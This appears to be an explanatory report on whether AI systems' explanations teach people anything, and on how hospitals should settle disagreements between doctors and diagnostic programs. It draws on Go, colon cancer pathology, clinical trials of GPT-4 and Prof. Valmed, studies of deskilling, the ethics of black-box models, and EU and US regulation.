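The judges accepted 96.5% of the moves but only about 55% of the explanations. Sometimes the model misused one of Go's more than 600 technical terms. At other times its explanation was too vague, as when it said that an opening move established "strong positional influence", which is true of many opening moves.

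The table also suggests that the explanations had little to do with how good the moves were. The move was right in 97% of cases with a correct explanation and in 37 of the 40 cases with an incorrect one. This is unsurprising because the model's reward depended on its move and its estimate of the chance of winning, not on whether its explanation was true. A student would learn something false from nearly one in five explanations, usually while being shown a good move.

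Rewarding good explanations is difficult because somebody has to judge them, and a panel of strong players cannot read millions. A possible substitute is to reward explanations that help a weaker program choose better moves in new positions. Schut and colleagues selected their concepts in a similar way, although an explanation that helps a program may not help a person. The most important test for teaching is whether players improve after reading the explanations, which judges' marks do not measure.

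### A warning sign in colon cancer

Ophthalmologists have already learned from a network's suggestions how to tell male retinas from female ones, but the skill has no clinical use because doctors know their patients' sex. Research on bowel cancer produced a more useful result. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues at Google trained a network to predict patients' survival from microscope images of their tumours. Standard features, such as how far the tumour had spread and how abnormal its cells looked, explained only about 18% of the variation in the network's scores.

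To find out what else mattered, the researchers used another network to sort small patches of the images into groups that looked alike. The mix of patches in a patient's images explained 73% to 80% of the variation. The group most closely linked to a high risk of death showed clusters of very abnormal tumour cells next to fat. People learned to identify it correctly about nine times in ten.

Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues tested the sign in 2023 by having pathologists look for it themselves in tissue from 258 patients with colon cancer. After adjustment for cancer stage, the death rate was about 55% higher among patients with the sign, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 7% to 125%.

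This goes further than the chess experiment, in which grandmasters earned marks for agreeing with AlphaZero, because the pathologists' observations had to predict which patients died. The sign could have failed that test even if the pathologists had recognised it perfectly. A doctor can also use the sign without the network and show a colleague where it is on the slide. But the patients' treatment was over when the pathologists looked at the tissue. To find out whether the sign can help future patients, researchers would need a trial in which doctors use it to decide who should have chemotherapy after surgery.

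## Deciding whether the human or the machine has the last word

A hospital that uses a diagnostic program has to decide what happens when a doctor disagrees with it. Letting the doctor overrule the program can lower accuracy, even if the doctor catches many of the program's mistakes.

### When review helps

Suppose a program is right in 85 of 100 cases. A doctor reviews all its answers, corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 10% of the right ones. That fixes 6 errors but adds 8.5, so the number of right answers falls from 85 to 82.5. It falls even though the doctor is four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, because the program gives nearly six times as many right answers as wrong ones.

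In general, if p is the program's accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers the doctor corrects and w is the share of right answers the doctor overturns, then

accuracy after review = p + (1 − p)c − pw

Review therefore helps only if (1 − p)c is greater than pw, which means that

c / w > p / (1 − p)

This gets harder to achieve as programs improve:

| Program's accuracy | c / w must exceed | Right answers that a doctor who corrects 40% of errors can afford to overturn |
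|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 7% |
| 95% | 19 | 2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

A doctor who overrules a machine's wrong answer corrects the error only if the doctor's own answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, but a doctor choosing among dozens of diagnoses may replace one mistake with another.

The result also depends on which cases the doctor reviews. Suppose the same program is confident in 80 of the 100 cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and unsure in the other 20, where it is right 45% of the time. If the doctor corrects and overturns answers at the same rates in both groups, the numbers of right answers are:

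| Cases | Program alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 confident | 76 | 70 |
| 20 unsure | 9 | 12.5 |
| All 100 | 85 | 82.5 |

A doctor who reviewed only the 20 cases the program was unsure about would raise the total to 88.5. This works only if the program is usually right when it is confident. KataGo was usually over 99% confident of winning shortly before it lost a ring of stones, so a reviewer who looked only at the positions it was unsure about would have missed its worst mistakes.

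### Trials of doctors with AI advice

In 2024 Goh and colleagues published *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez notes that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of physicians, from −4 to 8 points, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The physicians with GPT-4 were hardly faster, taking 519 seconds a case compared with 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

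Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had asked GPT-4 poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They tested none of these explanations. As in the o1 experiments, the marking scheme may also have favoured long written answers.

Later trials were more encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The clinician and the program assessed each case separately, and the program then described where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the program's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The program alone scored 90%. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on what to do next for a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and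 about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so part of the gain may have come from thinking or writing more.

People who know less may gain more from a model's advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports better diagnostic reasoning among students, who have less knowledge than experts to weigh against the model's advice.

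None of these trials found that a doctor with a language model did clearly better than the model alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a stronger model would make fewer errors for the doctor to correct.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

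Most of those experiments predated generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). If individual results follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

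The second comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because whichever of the person and the AI scored higher in an experiment may have been partly lucky. It also uses only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, since most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI explained its answers, and combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas to test. They themselves checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

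### Faster but no more accurate

The ALLIANCE trial (Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026 preprint) tested Prof. Valmed, a language model for diagnosis. The program received the EU's safety mark in March 2025, and European hospitals can already buy it. The researchers gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three difficult rheumatology cases. Each physician suggested diagnoses, then consulted either Prof. Valmed or ordinary sources and answered again.

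| | With Prof. Valmed | With ordinary sources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right before consulting | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis right after consulting | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the final three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The first two rows come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), and the third from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Only the difference in time was statistically significant. Saving nearly two minutes a case would be useful if doctors remained as accurate, but the trial cannot rule out a loss of accuracy. The trial used only three cases, so a different choice of diseases could also have changed the result considerably.

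Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the physicians who used it. The physicians may have largely accepted its answers, and the researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance. The physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so they became more overconfident. MedPage Today reported that about two-thirds called the program trustworthy, but only 36% said it was easy to correct mistakes when using it.

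A final score cannot show whether doctors accepted too much advice or too little. A doctor who follows every answer gets the same score as the program, and so does one who corrects many of its errors but changes equally many right answers to wrong ones. These two doctors need different training, so trials should report how often doctors corrected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice.

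### Whether doctors lose their skill

Even if review helps at first, doctors may become worse at it as they get used to a program. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a decline in four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They counted how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in examinations without the program. Sánchez reports that the rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. With 795 examinations before and 648 after, a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

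The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI use may have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Doctors using AI also found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved before AI was introduced. If lost skill were the only problem, the program should have made up for some or all of it. But this is not decisive, because a doctor who relies on the program may search less thoroughly and so show it less of the bowel.

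*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution about the finding, and *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says it is unclear whether changes in attention or eye movements explain it. A better study would randomly choose which doctors get the program, then test all of them without it a year later. The Polish result does not prove that AI erodes doctors' skill, but it is a good reason to monitor how they perform without AI.

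Suppose the doctor in the first example loses skill and corrects 30% of the program's errors instead of 40%, but still overturns 10% of its right answers. The total drops from 82.5 to 81. A hospital can reduce the risk of losing skill by having doctors commit to an answer before they see the program's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who did so scored only slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first, and the difference was not significant.

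### Should doctors rely on answers nobody can explain?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should care more about tested accuracy than about explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, works. Plausible explanations have also misled them, as with the heart-rhythm drugs that increased deaths in the 1980s. A hospital that insists on an explanation may therefore reject a more accurate program for a less accurate one with a convincing explanation.

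The comparison is imperfect because a program's behaviour, unlike the drug in a pill, can change from one hospital to another with the scanner, the patients or the wording of a note. Many programs have also been tested only on old records, where a dangerous rule can score well. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A program that used this rule to send such patients home would have looked accurate on the records.

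Caruana and colleagues found the problem by reading the model. London, who wants programs validated for each particular use, can reply that a proper trial would also have exposed it, but the trial would have done so by harming patients. The comparison with drugs therefore supports relying on a program that has passed a trial such as MASAI, as long as the hospital uses it in the same way, but gives little support for relying on one that has only scored well on stored images.

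Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma ask for broader evidence in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an answer without seeing how it was produced, if the process is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct results. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the software, checks that small changes do not disrupt it, a record of past successes and failures, and experts' knowledge of the field. They add that a reliable answer does not settle what to do for the patient, because that is also an ethical question.

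It is hard to decide which cases to count when measuring a program's accuracy. A program might be right for 90% of all patients, 80% of those over 70, and 50% of those over 70 with a metal hip. All three figures could apply to the same woman. The narrowest group resembles her most, but it may contain only a dozen people, too few for a dependable estimate. Durán and Jongsma's approach still works for common kinds of patient for whom the program has a long record. It is weakest for unusual patients and newly updated software. It is also hard to test a program against experts' knowledge when the program is valuable because it detects what experts miss.

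Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that developers should build readable models from the start. An explanation added afterwards cannot always match the original model, because if it did, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some patients. Rudin also doubts that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure, many models often fit about equally well, and at least one is likely to be simple.

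Her claim is much less certain for images, where individual pixels mean nothing to a doctor. In the retinal studies, a model using named measurements was much worse at identifying a patient's sex than networks using the whole photograph, although the model and the networks used different data. Rudin and others have built networks that compare part of an image with similar parts of earlier images. This shows a radiologist which earlier tumour a patch resembles, but not always how they are alike.

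People may also fail to notice the mistakes of a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how it worked were worse at spotting its large errors, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. This experiment did not involve doctors, and the asthma example shows that experts with time to study a model can find serious faults. Rudin's advice therefore applies best to developers working with ordinary patient records. They should build a readable model first and accept a black box only if it does clearly better on the same patients.

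Other writers are more concerned with the patient's consent. Rosalind McDougall, an Australian ethicist, argued in *Computer knows best?* (2019) that a program which ranks cancer treatments by expected survival is built on the assumption that living longer matters most. A patient might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. This is a serious objection to letting the program choose a treatment, but it applies equally to a transparent formula that ranks treatments in the same way. To consent, the patient needs to know the options, their likely results and how uncertain the predictions are. People consent to drugs on this basis without knowing how the drugs work.

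The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. A doctor who has 90 seconds to approve a program's answer, and no practical way to check it, could easily end up in this position. Making the program explain itself would not help if the explanation didn't reflect how it reached its answer. It would be fairer to hold the hospital and developer responsible for how well the program performs, and the doctor responsible for errors a competent doctor could have noticed.

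### What EU and US rules require

As of December 2026, the EU has passed detailed rules on human oversight of medical AI, but they do not apply yet. Article 14 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers high-risk systems, including most diagnostic programs that need outside approval as medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret their output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

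The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation kept the competence and training requirements. Programs already on the market by the deadline generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

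The EU may also reduce these duties before they apply. The European Commission can now limit them where product law gives equivalent protection, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* names medical devices as one of the areas concerned. The Commission has separately proposed a revision of medical device law that would amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which determines how the Act applies to each product. Until any of this takes effect, diagnostic programs still have to meet the existing medical device rules.

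The AI Act requires a program to be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output, without requiring a reason for every answer. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but only for a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnosis, and the high-risk duties for triage start on 2 December 2027.

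EU data protection law restricts important decisions made solely by automated means and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind them. The restriction does not apply when a doctor really makes the decision. Merely signing off on the machine's answer may not be enough, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 credit-scoring case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

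Under the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it lets them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on those recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a cancer detector like REDMOD would count as a device even if doctors could fully review the basis for its results. A program that suggests diagnoses from written notes might be exempt.

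The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains its interpretation of this law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It recommends that developers meet the review condition by describing in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because the doctor would have no time for the review. The guidance is not binding. FDA policies for devices still apply to software that patients use themselves.

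Much of what the agency asks for is evidence of reliability, which is close to what Durán and Jongsma propose, but it also wants doctors to see how the logic applied to their patient. A program that fails the review condition remains legal but becomes subject to device regulation, and the developers of many diagnostic programs must then satisfy the FDA before selling them. This route is closer to London's view, because evidence of performance can make up for the lack of an explanation.

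Article 14 and the American exemption require that a person be able to overrule or review the program, but they don't require doctors to reconsider every answer from scratch. A hospital can meet this requirement and still tell doctors when overruling the program is likely to help.

### A procedure for disagreements

A hospital should first find out how often the program, its own doctors, and the two together are right about the kind of patient in question. Until it has these figures, the doctor should decide while the program runs in the background and the hospital collects them. If the program recommends treatments, the figures have to come from trials of those treatments.

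The choice of who has the last word should also depend on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose missing a cancer does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up scan. A scan is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it will catch a cancer exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. With a threshold that low, a doctor's suspicion can justify a scan even if the program is usually right when they disagree, and the program's warning can justify one even if the doctor sees nothing. Neither needs the power to overrule the other's concern. But if the next step is surgery, a false alarm does far more harm, and one unexplained warning should not be enough.

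If a safe and reasonably quick check exists, the hospital should use it before arguing about who has the last word. A blood test, another scan or a colleague who has not seen either answer may resolve the disagreement. The check has to be accurate enough to change the decision, and any delay it causes in treatment counts against it.

When no useful check is available, the doctor should ask whether they have information that the program was not given. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should overrule the formula. A doctor may similarly know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week or that a shadow on the scan is an old surgical scar. The case for overruling the program is weaker when the doctor only wants to give more weight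 to a fact it was already given, because the program may have learned from thousands of patients how much that fact matters.

Doctors can easily persuade themselves that they have found a broken leg, so the hospital should record the reason for each disagreement and compare it with the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has done this for 400 disagreements over a yes-or-no diagnosis:

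| Doctor's reason | Disagreements | Doctor right | Program right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the program lacked | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| A different judgement of the same facts | 320 | 90 | 230 |
| All | 400 | 150 | 250 |

Of these patients, 150 would get the right diagnosis if the doctor always had the last word, and 250 would if the program always did. If the doctor had the last word only when they had a new fact, 290 would. The hospital could make this its normal rule and let doctors depart from it if they explain why. Where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the hospital should count the harm instead of the number of right answers.

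A Go professional can use the same procedure much more easily. If an engine rates her planned opening move as poor, she can test that rating by playing the position out against the engine. She should usually accept the rating, but she may reasonably choose a slightly worse move that suits her, like the shogi professional who still plays side pawn capture.

The hospital needs to keep its figures up to date. It should follow up some of the patients whom both the doctor and the program cleared, because mistakes they both make won't appear in a record of their disagreements. It should also have doctors handle some cases without the program, to keep them in practice and so that it can see whether their skills are declining. When the software, the scanner or the mix of patients changes, it should check the rule again on new cases before relying on it.
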